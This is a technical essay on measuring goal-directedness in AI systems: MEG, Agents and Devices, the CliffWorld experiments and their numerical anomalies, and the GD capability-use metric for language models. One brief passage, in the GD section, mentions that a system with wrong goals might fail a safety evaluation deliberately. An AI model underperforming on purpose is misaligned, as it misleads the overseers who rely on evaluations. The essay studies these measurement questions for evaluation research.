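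In longer problems, the score can miss more goal-directedness, depending on the targets. Suppose the corridor is long enough for ten moves, and a creature alternates between right and left, ending where it started. Of the 1,024 possible paths, 252 end there, so its score over the end square is log(1,024/252) = 1.40, out of a maximum of 6.93. But suppose the utility can depend on every square the creature visits. Then a function that gives 1 for each move ending on the starting square or the one to its right makes this alternation uniquely optimal, and the creature scores 6.93, even though no action is among the targets.

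### Comparing goals with simpler explanations

Another remedy is to favour simple goals, or to ask whether a description without goals would do as well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, did both. They compared two hypotheses about a system. On the first, it is a device that maps its inputs to outputs by some rule. On the second, it is an agent that acts nearly optimally for some utility function. Each hypothesis is a weighted average over many specific devices or agents. With equal prior probabilities, the probability that the system is an agent is

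P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g and M_d are the average probabilities that the agents and the devices give to the observed actions.

The averaging discourages overfitting, because a utility function that fits perfectly contributes only in proportion to its prior weight. MEG instead uses the full score of the best-fitting one. In the most general version, the weight of a device or a utility function halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so a long list of arbitrary preferences gets little weight.

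Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version on a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each device chose its next move from its last move and the type of cell in front of it. Each agent headed for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some unknown rate of mistakes. The table gives minus the log probability of several paths under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better explanation:

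| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference between the two numbers is the log of the odds. For the straight path it is 6.85, which gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow path also counts as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule does even worse at predicting the route. In the fifth row, the agents could switch goals partway. If they could not, their number would rise to 92.14 and the path would count as a device's, so the result depends on which kinds of agent the evaluator considers.

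In the last row, the random path gets a probability of 0.92 of coming from a device, although a uniform guess would have scored 100 × log 4 = 138.63, better than either hypothesis. Unlike MEG, this method can only divide probability between an agent and a device, even when neither explains the path.

The same formulas apply to the mouse. Suppose an agent's only possible goal is cheese, with every success rate equally likely in advance. Suppose a device has a separate, equally unknown habit for each side. After five trials on each side, the probability that the mouse always found the cheese is 1/11 under the agent hypothesis and 1/36 under the device hypothesis, so the odds are only about 3 to 1 in favour of an agent. If the mouse always went left, the odds are 77 to 1 in favour of a device, although this mouse gets the maximum MEG over S and T.

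After 100 trials, the odds that the perfect mouse is an agent rather than a device are only 26 to 1, while the odds against random choice are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. "Go to the side where the cheese is" describes a reactive device almost as economically as "get the cheese" describes an agent. Orseau and colleagues similarly note that a thermostat is about as simple to describe as a device or as an agent. Their method is closer than MEG to Dennett's test, because it checks whether the goal adds anything to a simple mechanical description. However, the answer depends on the prior weights. If a device can be any computer program, it can be one that plans its actions to achieve a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, but then they have to reduce the weight of agents so that not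 everything looks like one. They accept that the result is a subjective probability.

### Sampling policies and rewards

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares ways of generating policies. One way is to pick a policy uniformly at random. Another is to pick a reward function at random and find an optimal or near-optimal policy for it. A third is to do the same with a sparse reward function, which rewards only a few states or transitions. Xu and Rivera treat sparse reward functions as simple, since a goal that involves only a few states can be specified more briefly than one that involves all of them.

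Their measure is a likelihood ratio, the probability that a more goal-directed method generates the observed policy divided by the probability that a less goal-directed one does. In the corridor, a deterministic policy specifies a move from the starting square and from the squares on either side of it, so there are eight policies, each with probability 1/8 under random choice. If the three end squares get independent random rewards, six of the policies each have probability 1/6 under the more goal-directed method, for a ratio of 1.33.

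The other two are never optimal and get a ratio of zero. One of these goes right first but would go left from either of the next two squares. Its second moves imply that it prefers the far left to the middle and the middle to the far right, so it should have gone left first. MEG would not detect the inconsistency, because a policy's choices in states it never reaches do not affect its score. This policy's MEG over the end square is 0.693, the same as for any other policy that goes right and then left.

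In larger problems, the probabilities are impractical to calculate. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two methods. If the classifier gives a probability c that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c), so a probability of 0.8 means a ratio of 4. They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated deterministic MDPs with ten states and four actions, solving half of them and assigning random policies to the rest. The most informative feature was how often the policy chose actions that left the state unchanged. Optimal policies tended to avoid these actions.

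The evidence for the sparsity part is weaker. In these MDPs, the classifiers could distinguish optimal policies from random ones, but Xu and Rivera found them inadequate for distinguishing sparse rewards from dense ones. They had more success with the language model LLaMA-2-7B, which they fine-tuned on mathematics problems using a training signal from either one token per sequence or all of them. A classifier using the models' internal activations could distinguish the two versions on a second set of problems. This shows that the choice of training signal detectably affects the activations, but it isn't clear that the effect has anything to do with goals.

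The paper also describes a measure by Vanessa Kosoy that addresses the triviality problem more directly. For each utility function, it takes the length of the shortest description of any policy that does at least as well as the observed one, and subtracts the length of the utility function's own description. A utility function that just lists what the system does scores close to zero, because its description is about as long as the policy's. A goal scores high if it has a short description but only complicated policies can achieve it. The measure is unusable in practice because it requires a search over all utility functions and all possible computing machines.

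One could add a cruder penalty to MEG, based on the length of the utility function's description. The penalty applies once, while the gain from better predictions accumulates with every trial. For the mouse that does better on the left, letting the value of cheese depend on which side it is on raises the score from 0.193 to 0.270. If that refinement takes five extra bits (3.47 nats) to describe, the accumulated gain outweighs the penalty after about 45 trials. This would protect against reading too much into a short recording. With enough data, however, the penalty becomes negligible for any fixed policy, and a consistent twitch would again count as a goal.

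Simplicity doesn't identify the true goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing a policy can't determine which reward function and way of planning produced it. For example, a utility of 1 for cheese with β = 0.693 gives the same policy as a utility of −1 with β = −0.693, so the mouse could be seeking cheese fairly well or avoiding it badly. A reasonable preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out wrong answers that would harm anyone who acted on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some assumptions about what the agent values have to come from outside the observations. This affects the interpretation of the winning utility function more than the score, which is the same for both utilities.

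### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard's question about whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese is part of a broader objection about how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might also just want to stop being hungry. In general, they ask how to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition, such as winning a tennis match from winning it in under an hour. They argue that this is very hard without precise definitions of the goals.

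Choosing different targets can settle some of these questions if the trials include cases where the possible goals predict different behavior. Suppose each trial contains one piece of cheese, with equal chances of being a familiar kind or a new kind, and the mouse can tell which. It always goes to the familiar kind but moves at random when the cheese is new. It gets cheese in 75 percent of trials, so its score for wanting any cheese is 0.131. Its score for wanting only the familiar kind is 0.347, because that goal correctly predicts both its reliable moves and its random ones. A mouse that always went to both kinds would score 0.693 for wanting any cheese, and distinguishing between the kinds could not raise that score. If the new kind never appeared, the two goals would predict the same behavior, so no choice of targets could tell them apart.

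It is harder to tell whether the mouse's goal concerns the cheese or its own hunger. If the mouse's move can affect its hunger only through eating the cheese, then by Theorem 4.1 its score over hunger cannot exceed its score over cheese. Here the two scores are equal, even if the cheese satisfies the mouse only 90 percent of the time, because the average utility over hunger is a shifted and rescaled utility over cheese. To tell the two goals apart, the experimenter has to change the situation, for example by feeding the mouse before half of the trials. If the mouse then always goes to the cheese when hungry and moves at random when fed, it scores 0.131 over cheese and 0.347 over whether it ends the trial hungry. The theorem no longer applies, because being fed affects both the mouse's move and its hunger.

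These comparisons work only for distinctions that the evaluator has thought to include. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior commitments, including the choice of causal variables. One plausible set of variables may reveal an agent where another does not. Rajcic and Søgaard are nonetheless open to using such measures as practical tools, if evaluators state their modelling assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings. For an unknown utility function, that means reporting the targets along with the score, because the mouse that always goes left can score zero or the maximum depending on whether S is one of the targets.

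## Computing the score on a small gridworld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG, with known and unknown utility functions, on a gridworld called CliffWorld. The broad pattern of their results matches the theory's predictions, but several individual numbers do not, and one column looks about ten times too small.

### CliffWorld

CliffWorld has 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is the top right corner, and the eight squares between them are a cliff. The agent gets a reward of +10 for each step on the goal, −10 for each step on the cliff and −1 for each step anywhere else. Falling off the cliff doesn't end the episode. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended to go. A good agent moves down, crosses the grid at a safe distance from the cliff, comes back up at the far end and stays on the goal.

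The environment is part of seals, the *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, a toolkit for testing methods such as reward learning and imitation learning.

The score can be at most the number of decisions in an episode (the horizon) times the log of the number of actions. The MEG paper gives neither figure. In seals, each user sets the horizon. MacDermott and colleagues adapted their algorithm from the imitation library. Two pages of that library's documentation use a seven-column CliffWorld. The horizon is 8 in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)* and 40 in *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

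The four actions appear to be the four diagonal moves. The best return reported on the second of these pages is 334, which corresponds to 34 steps on the goal and 6 elsewhere. The agent therefore crossed six columns in six moves even though it also had to go below the cliff, which is possible only if a single move changes both its row and its column.

With four actions, each decision adds log 4, or 1.386 nats, to the ceiling. The ceiling is therefore 11.1 for a horizon of 8 and 55.5 for a horizon of 40. The last decision can't affect any reward, because the reward depends on the square the agent already occupies, so the highest achievable scores are 9.7 and 54.1. The highest score in the MEG paper is 37.8. If there are four actions, that score requires at least 28 decisions that can affect reward, and so a horizon of at least 29.

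### Algorithm 2

When the utility function is known, Algorithm 1 finds the best β by gradient ascent. Algorithm 2 handles the unknown case by learning a utility function at the same time. The utility function is a neural network that takes a square as its input and returns a number, with a single hidden layer of 256 units. Its weights, written θ, start at random values. Each round then has four steps:

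1. Run soft value iteration with the current utilities and the current β to get a predictor.
2. Compute g_β, the observed policy's expected utility minus the predictor's, as in Algorithm 1.
3. Compute g_θ = E_π[∇U] − E_soft[∇U], where ∇U is the gradient of total utility with respect to the weights, averaged first under the observed policy and then under the predictor.
4. Replace β with β + αg_β and θ with θ + αg_θ, where α is the learning rate.

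Utility depends only on which squares the agent visits, so in the third step g_θ raises the utility of squares that the observed policy visits more often than the predictor does, and lowers the utility of squares it visits less often. If the visit frequencies match, the gradient is zero.

Line 8 of the printed algorithm has a misprint that replaces θ with β + αg_θ, which would overwrite every weight in the network with a number close to β. The printed g_θ also lacks a factor of β. While β is positive, this changes only the size of the step, but if β becomes negative, the update moves the utilities in the wrong direction. The easiest way to avoid the problem is to fix β at 1. This doesn't limit the utilities the network can represent, because it can rescale its output or reverse its sign. The routine in imitation works this way and has no β.

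Every choice of θ and β gives a predictor in the maximum entropy policy set for the class, so its accuracy cannot exceed that of the best predictor in the set. But accuracy is not concave in a network's weights, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. Algorithm 2 therefore gives only a lower bound on MEG. If the evaluator estimates the visits by sampling, the bound is approximate.

On a grid this small, an evaluator could avoid local maxima by replacing the network with a table of 40 numbers, one for each square. Each policy's expected utility is linear in the table's entries, so with β fixed at 1, the accuracy is concave in those entries, for the same reason that it is concave in β when the utility is known. Gradient ascent with a suitable learning rate will therefore approach the true score. Networks become useful when there are too many states to list.

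The learned utilities can fit the behaviour well without resembling the real rewards. In the example with a horizon of 40, a network of the same size was trained by imitation on the visits of a soft-optimal agent. The resulting policy earned an average of 324.8, compared with the agent's 325.1, and visited each square about as often as the agent did. However, the network assigned nearly as much utility to the squares below the goal as to the goal itself, because the wind would soon blow the agent up from them. The policy from a simpler model, in which utility was a linear function of the coordinates, earned only 115.9.

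### Adding random mistakes

The first experiment used ε-greedy policies, which choose an action at random with probability ε and otherwise take the best one. MacDermott and colleagues scored each policy against the environment's reward and against the class of utility functions the network could learn. The unknown-utility scores are averages over several random starts, and the ± figures presumably give the spread.

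| ε | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes more random. MacDermott and colleagues expected this, since a nearly uniform policy doesn't look goal-directed for any utility function over squares.

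The known-utility scores look doubtful, and a rough calculation suggests that 2.4 is much too low. In the second experiment, an optimal policy for the same reward scores 37.8, so making one action in ten random appears to remove 94 percent of the score. Some drop is inevitable because the score is steepest near the optimum, but for the mouse, falling from 100 to 95 percent success removed only 29 percent.

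In this example, the agent is on the goal with one rewarded step left, and we assume it has four diagonal moves. The up-right move keeps it in the corner. The table below shows how much each of the other moves reduces its expected reward at the next step. It also shows the probability that a soft-optimal predictor with β = 0.3 assigns to each move, and the probability that the agent makes that move when ε = 0.1.

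| Move | Expected loss | Predictor | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up and right | 0 | 0.894 | 0.925 |
| Down and right | 7.7 | 0.089 | 0.025 |
| Down and left | 13.7 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Up and left | 20 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

The predictor's expected log probability is −0.422, which is 0.964 nats better than a uniform guess. These figures barely change when more steps remain, so three such decisions would contribute more than 2.4 nats. A 29-step episode has about 18 of these decisions after the agent has crossed the grid. Together they contribute around 17 nats, not counting the crossing, and a better β could only raise this total.

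The scores in the known-utility column may be too small by a factor of ten. Multiplying them by ten gives 24, 15 and 9.5 in the first three rows, and all nine results are below the unknown-utility scores, as they should be, often not far below. This is a guess from the pattern, and a search for β that stopped far too early could also produce low scores. It would take a rerun to tell which explanation is right.

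The small rise from 0.001 to 0.008 at the bottom of the column may have a more benign explanation. In an MDP, the known-utility score is zero only when a policy's expected utility equals that of the uniform policy. As ε increases, the agent's expected utility may fall past that level at around 0.8, be slightly below it at 0.9, and return to it at 1. An agent that drifts right but can't steer might well do worse than a random one, because it leaves the safe starting square and ends up on the cliff. If so, the best β at ε = 0.9 would be negative.

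### Widening the goal

In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal region to a length of 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares along the top row and down the last column. They scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Length of goal region | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
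| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score roughly halves, while the unknown-utility score hardly changes. The corridor shows why. Suppose a decision-maker always goes right twice. If only the far right square gives a reward, the score is 1.386, as before. If both ends give a reward, two of the four paths are optimal and the score is 0.693. If the far right and middle squares give a reward, three paths are optimal and the score is 0.288, although the behaviour is the same in all three cases.

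When the utility function is unknown, the evaluator can always choose the one that rewards only the far right. Going right twice is uniquely optimal for that function, so the score is 1.386 in all three cases. MacDermott and colleagues explain the CliffWorld results in the same way. Their plots of the squares visited show that even when the goal region is longest, the optimal policy consistently heads for one part of it. A utility function that rewards only that part predicts the policy better than the real reward does.

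This depends on which optimal policy the evaluator scores. In the corridor where both ends give reward, a policy that chose an end by coin toss would also be optimal. Its unknown-utility score over the end square would be 0.693, the same as its known-utility score, because no narrower goal would predict its behaviour better. In CliffWorld, the agent has a reason to head for the nearest goal squares because it loses 11 points for every step elsewhere. But once there, it may have several equally good ways to stay in a large goal region, and a policy that chose among them at random would get a lower unknown-utility score.

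According to the paper, the known-utility score falls as the task gets easier, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the region grows from three squares to four. Random starts can't be the cause, because the known-utility calculation doesn't use them. The rise need not be an error, because adding a goal square can break a tie between optimal paths. Suppose the corridor gives rewards after each move, as CliffWorld does, and only the starting square has a reward. Going right and then left is as good as going left and then right, so the score is 0.693. If the square to the right of the start also has a reward, going right and then left gets a total reward of 2 and every other path gets at most 1, so the score of an optimal policy rises to 1.386. Something similar may have happened in CliffWorld, or the search for β may have stopped too early for the region of three squares.

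The other oddity is in the first row, where the unknown-utility score is 3.5 nats lower than the known one. A network with 256 hidden units can give each of the 40 squares any value, including its true reward, so the true unknown-utility score must be at least the known score of 37.8. The optimisation was most likely incomplete. The spread of 2.6 is much larger than in the other rows, which suggests that some starts did considerably better than others. The remaining unknown-utility scores could also be too low, but the known scores in those rows are too small to show it.

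### Checks for a rerun

MacDermott and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop with four processor cores and 24 GB of memory. They published the code and a notebook that computes MEG for any MDP small enough to write out as tables. An evaluator who repeats the experiments or adapts the code to another problem can catch most of the errors above with a few checks.

1. Make sure that the program sees the whole state. CliffWorld normally gives the agent only partial observations, and imitation's example uses a wrapper to expose the hidden state and turn the problem into an MDP.
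2. Print the horizon, the number of actions and the ceiling with every result. The ceiling minus the policy's causal entropy is a tighter limit. With ε at 0.1 and four actions, this is 1.037 nats per decision, or 29.0 for 28 decisions. The published 26.1 passes.
3. Score the uniform policy. Both versions should give zero, and a positive score means that there is a bug.
4. Start the network several times and keep the highest score. The published figures are averages, but if every run gives a lower bound, the highest is the closest to the truth.
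5. Compare the result with the known-utility score. If the class contains the real reward and the unknown-utility score is lower, start a new run from the real reward. On a small grid, use a table of utilities instead of a network.
6. Report the best β for the known utility function. A negative value at ε = 0.9 would support the explanation above for the small rise there.

The code in `imitation` needs one further correction when the observed policy isn't soft-optimal. Its planner rewards the square occupied at each decision, but its visit counts also include the square reached after the last decision. The predictor makes the last move at random, since no reward depends on it, whereas an ε-greedy agent on the goal will usually stay there. No utility function can remove that difference, so fitting the counts distorts the utilities. Dropping the final square from both the predicted and observed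 counts fixes this.

Using exact visit counts also helps when the policy is known. In the imitation library's example, the largest gap between observed and predicted visits to any square was 0.05 after 750 steps of training on exact counts. With ten recorded episodes instead, the gap stayed at about 0.5 and the network's weights kept growing.

### Larger problems since 2024

CliffWorld still seems to be the largest problem for which anyone has published a MEG score. MacDermott and colleagues warned that the calculation might be intractable in high-dimensional settings and left larger experiments to future work. Later studies of language models have cited MEG but measured something else. For example, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which Everitt also co-wrote, compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities.

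Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to the setting of MEG in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls. They reported how often the model's moves were optimal and how far its distribution of moves was from an optimal policy's.

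They could have computed known-utility MEG as well. Soft value iteration has to cover the states of the environment, of which there are at most 225 here, and the size of the agent's neural network makes no difference. These grids are deterministic and the agent sees everything. If utility is 1 for reaching the goal in time and 0 otherwise, the calculation reduces to two success rates, u for the agent and u₀ for random moves:

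MEG = u log(u/u₀) + (1 − u) log((1 − u)/(1 − u₀)).

In the corridor, u = 0.9025 and u₀ = 0.25 give a score of 0.960, as before. On a grid where random moves succeed 1 percent of the time, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would score 3.82. The evaluator would still need enough episodes to estimate u reliably. Arghal and colleagues ran ten on each grid.

When MEG is computed from recordings of a language model, the probabilities the model assigns to its moves may also be a poor measure of its policy. Arghal and colleagues found that once the model finished its written reasoning, it assigned a probability close to 1 to the move it had settled on, even when it might have reached a different move on another run. They therefore estimated the policy from how often the model made each move. An evaluator computing MEG should do the same, because using the assigned probabilities will make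 the model look far less random than it is.

Problems with several agents are harder. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that move simultaneously, each observing the other's decision. The arrows then form a cycle, so the joint distribution no longer factorises and MEG is undefined. But neither mouse can see a move that the other is still making. If each sees the other's previous move instead, the cycle disappears, and an evaluator scoring one mouse can treat the other's policy as part of the environment. This avoids solving for an equilibrium, which Rajcic and Søgaard say takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The state space still grows with the number of agents. On CliffWorld's 40 squares, two agents have 1,600 joint positions and four have 2.56 million.

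## When a score misleads and what to use instead

A correctly calculated MEG score can still mislead. It reflects only the situations the system encountered, and it cannot distinguish weak ability from weak effort. It also does not account for how other agents would respond to a change in the system's policy, or for what happens inside the system.

### When circumstances change

MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores when they take different actions at the start and so spend their time in different places. Suppose a mouse chooses between a blue room and a green room, then has ten trials with cheese in the room it chose. In the blue room it always goes to the cheese, and in the green room it moves at random. If it chooses the blue room, it gets all ten pieces and scores 10 log 2, or 6.93 nats. If it chooses the green room, it gets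 five pieces on average, as a random mouse would, and scores zero. The two policies differ only in the first decision, yet with 1,000 trials instead of ten, their scores would be 693 nats apart. An evaluator can discover the problem by also starting the mouse in the room it doesn't choose.

Changing the circumstances can also show that the evaluator has named the wrong goal. Suppose a lamp always hangs over the cheese, and the mouse always goes to the lamp. It scores 0.693 both for getting cheese and for reaching the lamp. If the experimenter then hangs the lamp on a random side, the score for the lamp stays at 0.693 and the score for cheese drops to zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that "true" goals, unlike spurious ones, predict behaviour across such changes.

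Moving the lamp is an intervention on the causal model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) represents every such shift as a new conditional distribution for one or more variables in a CID. In its example of an AI that reports the weather, a move to hotter countries changes the mean of the temperature readings from 10°C to 20°C and the standard deviation from 5°C to 4°C.

One early reader of the MEG paper raised the case of a rock that happens to be the right size to seal a water bottle. Suppose only one of ten possible sizes fits. If a modeller treats the rock's size as a decision, the rock gets the maximum score, log 10, or 2.30. The reader's test was whether the rock would change size to fit a different opening, which it wouldn't.

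### Testing whether a system adapts

Kenton and colleagues use this test to define an agent as something that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. They pair each ordinary variable in a causal model with a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its parents. In their example of a mouse on ice, the mechanisms include the probability p that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, the probability q that the cheese is on the right, and the mouse's decision rule.

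With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese and has noticed the change will now go left. This switch shows that the mouse's decision rule depends on how moves affect position.

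Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in p, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so if the mouse responds to changes in q, it must care about the cheese itself.

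A change in a mechanism has to last long enough for the system to learn about it. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the grid many times under the same conditions and observing the decision rule it settles on. Anything that cannot learn fails the test. For example, if someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep operating it as before. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Likewise, a trained policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent under this definition, but the training process that produced it is. Testing a finished AI system may therefore mean retraining it under different conditions.

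The method can reveal influence that an ordinary CID leaves ambiguous. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues noticed that this might fail if the user model was built from past clicks, because a change in how people react to recommendations would then change the predicted clicks and, in turn, the recommender's policy.

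Their algorithms provably recover the correct diagram, but the proof assumes that agents choose optimally in every situation and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its parents. The mouse that misses the cheese one time in five violates the first assumption.

MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers, and the MEG paper lists several objections to the earlier method. The most important is that nothing defines what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can describe essentially the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method gives a yes-or-no answer, although agency seems to be a matter of degree, and that it is too theoretical to apply. The idea of repeated trials partly answers the first objection, because a mechanism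 can be defined as anything that stays the same long enough for the system to learn it. But the modeller still has to decide how long is long enough.

MacDermott and colleagues call MEG's failure to generalise beyond the observed situations its main drawback. They suggest that computing MEG on the distributions that result from interventions might fix this, but they leave that extension to future work.

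In simple cases an evaluator can already approximate it by turning the changed condition into a variable. Suppose the bottle's opening is equally likely to be any of the ten sizes, and the diagram has an arrow from the opening's size to the rock's size. A rock of fixed size now fits one time in ten, as often as a random choice would, so its score falls from 2.30 to zero. A person who always picks the right stopper still scores 2.30.

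The result depends on which changes the evaluator includes and how often each occurs. If the original opening appears in 90 percent of trials and the other nine sizes share the rest equally, the rock still scores 1.76. The result also depends on whether the evaluator pools the trials before scoring them. Scoring each opening separately would give 2.30 for the one the rock fits and 0.105 for each of the others, because MEG also gives consistent failure a positive score. With all ten openings equally common, the average would be 0.325, whereas pooling would give zero. Pooling is better here because it tests whether one goal, pursued with one level of skill, predicts the rock's size across all the openings.

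### Weak ability and weak effort

In an MDP, a weak agent that tries hard can get the same known-utility score as a strong agent that hardly tries. Suppose a mouse always follows its sense of smell, which points to the correct side only 60 percent of the time. It scores 0.020, the same as a mouse that can see the cheese clearly but goes to it only 60 percent of the time.

If poor senses are the only problem, the evaluator can solve it by changing the diagram so that the first mouse observes the smell instead of the cheese's side. Following the smell is then the only optimal policy, so the first mouse scores 0.693, while the second still scores 0.020. Poor memory and poor planning are more likely to hold back a language model, but they are much harder to represent in a diagram.

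*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* takes a different approach. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

Here R is the system's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random choice, and R_c is the best performance possible with the system's capabilities. A system that makes full use of its capabilities gets 1 and random behaviour gets 0. A result above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated the capabilities. The mouse with the poor sense of smell gets (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5) = 1. The mouse that can see the cheese gets (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

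The difficulty is in finding R_c. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues used tasks with simulated blocks that break down into smaller parts, and tested each model on the parts separately:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower it can from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
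| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. In the plan-and-execute task, each action had a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update from the environment had a 20 percent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

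R_c for the information-gathering task comes from a simulated agent. This agent receives the true block heights plus random errors, drawn from those the model made when its only task was to estimate a height, and stacks the two blocks that then seem tallest. With four blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 centimetres and the tallest pair has an average of 17. If the simulated agent averages 16.8 and the model itself averages 16.2, the model's GD is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

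They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times at each block count (three, four and five). Most models didn't make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and any shortfall in these two was within the margin of error. All these models are now far behind the best available, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging current AI.

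The most common failure was taking too few measurements. On average, every model measured each block fewer times when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

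The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that GD measures a fairly stable property. Longer conversations didn't fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when researchers led them through the parts one at a time in a single conversation than when they did the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance in the information-gathering task, but it still performed well below what its capabilities allowed.

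The method assumes that models try their best on the smaller tasks. A model that is as careless on these as on the larger task will look less capable, and therefore more goal-directed, than it is. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals might fail a safety evaluation because failing serves those goals. GD covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that skips measurements may be pursuing another goal well, such as finishing quickly.

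GD and MEG are most useful together. A model that does its best on a task where almost any behaviour succeeds gets a GD of 1 but a low MEG, because its behaviour gives little evidence of a goal. If a model gets a high GD and a low MEG on a difficult task, weak ability is a likely explanation.

### Other agents

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that MEG breaks down when several agents influence each other. In their example, two mice smell cheese and observe each other's decisions. If both benefit whenever either finds the cheese, neither has a reason to mislead the other, but if they are competing to get there first, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do.

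The difficulty remains when the mice take turns. When the second mouse sees the first walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on the first mouse's strategy, which may depend on what it expects the second to do, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes modelling goal-directedness computationally intractable, which is part of their case that nobody can measure it objectively.

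An evaluator can treat the other mouse's policy as part of the environment. This works because scoring a mouse, unlike finding its best strategy, only requires knowing how the other mouse behaves, not how it should behave. If the other mouse bluffs, or reacts to what the first mouse did earlier in the episode, that behavior is part of its policy too.

This approach leaves out how the other agent would respond if the first agent changed its policy. Suppose a mouse hides on the left or right and a cat searches one side. If the cat searches the left 80 percent of the time, a mouse that always hides on the right scores 0.693 for escaping. But a cat that learns would soon start searching the right. Against such a cat, the mouse does best to hide on each side half of the time, and the cat does best to search each side half of the time. This pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, because neither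 player can do better by changing only its own policy. With the cat's policy held fixed, the mouse escapes half of the time whatever it does, so it scores zero. The cat scores zero for the same reason, so two expert players get the same scores as two players who choose sides by flipping coins.

Again, an intervention can reveal what the score misses. The experimenter could make the cat favour the left, give the mouse time to learn, and see whether the mouse starts hiding on the right. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines agency in games this way. In its main version, an agent is something that responds optimally for its utility function in every context, where the context includes the other agents' policies.

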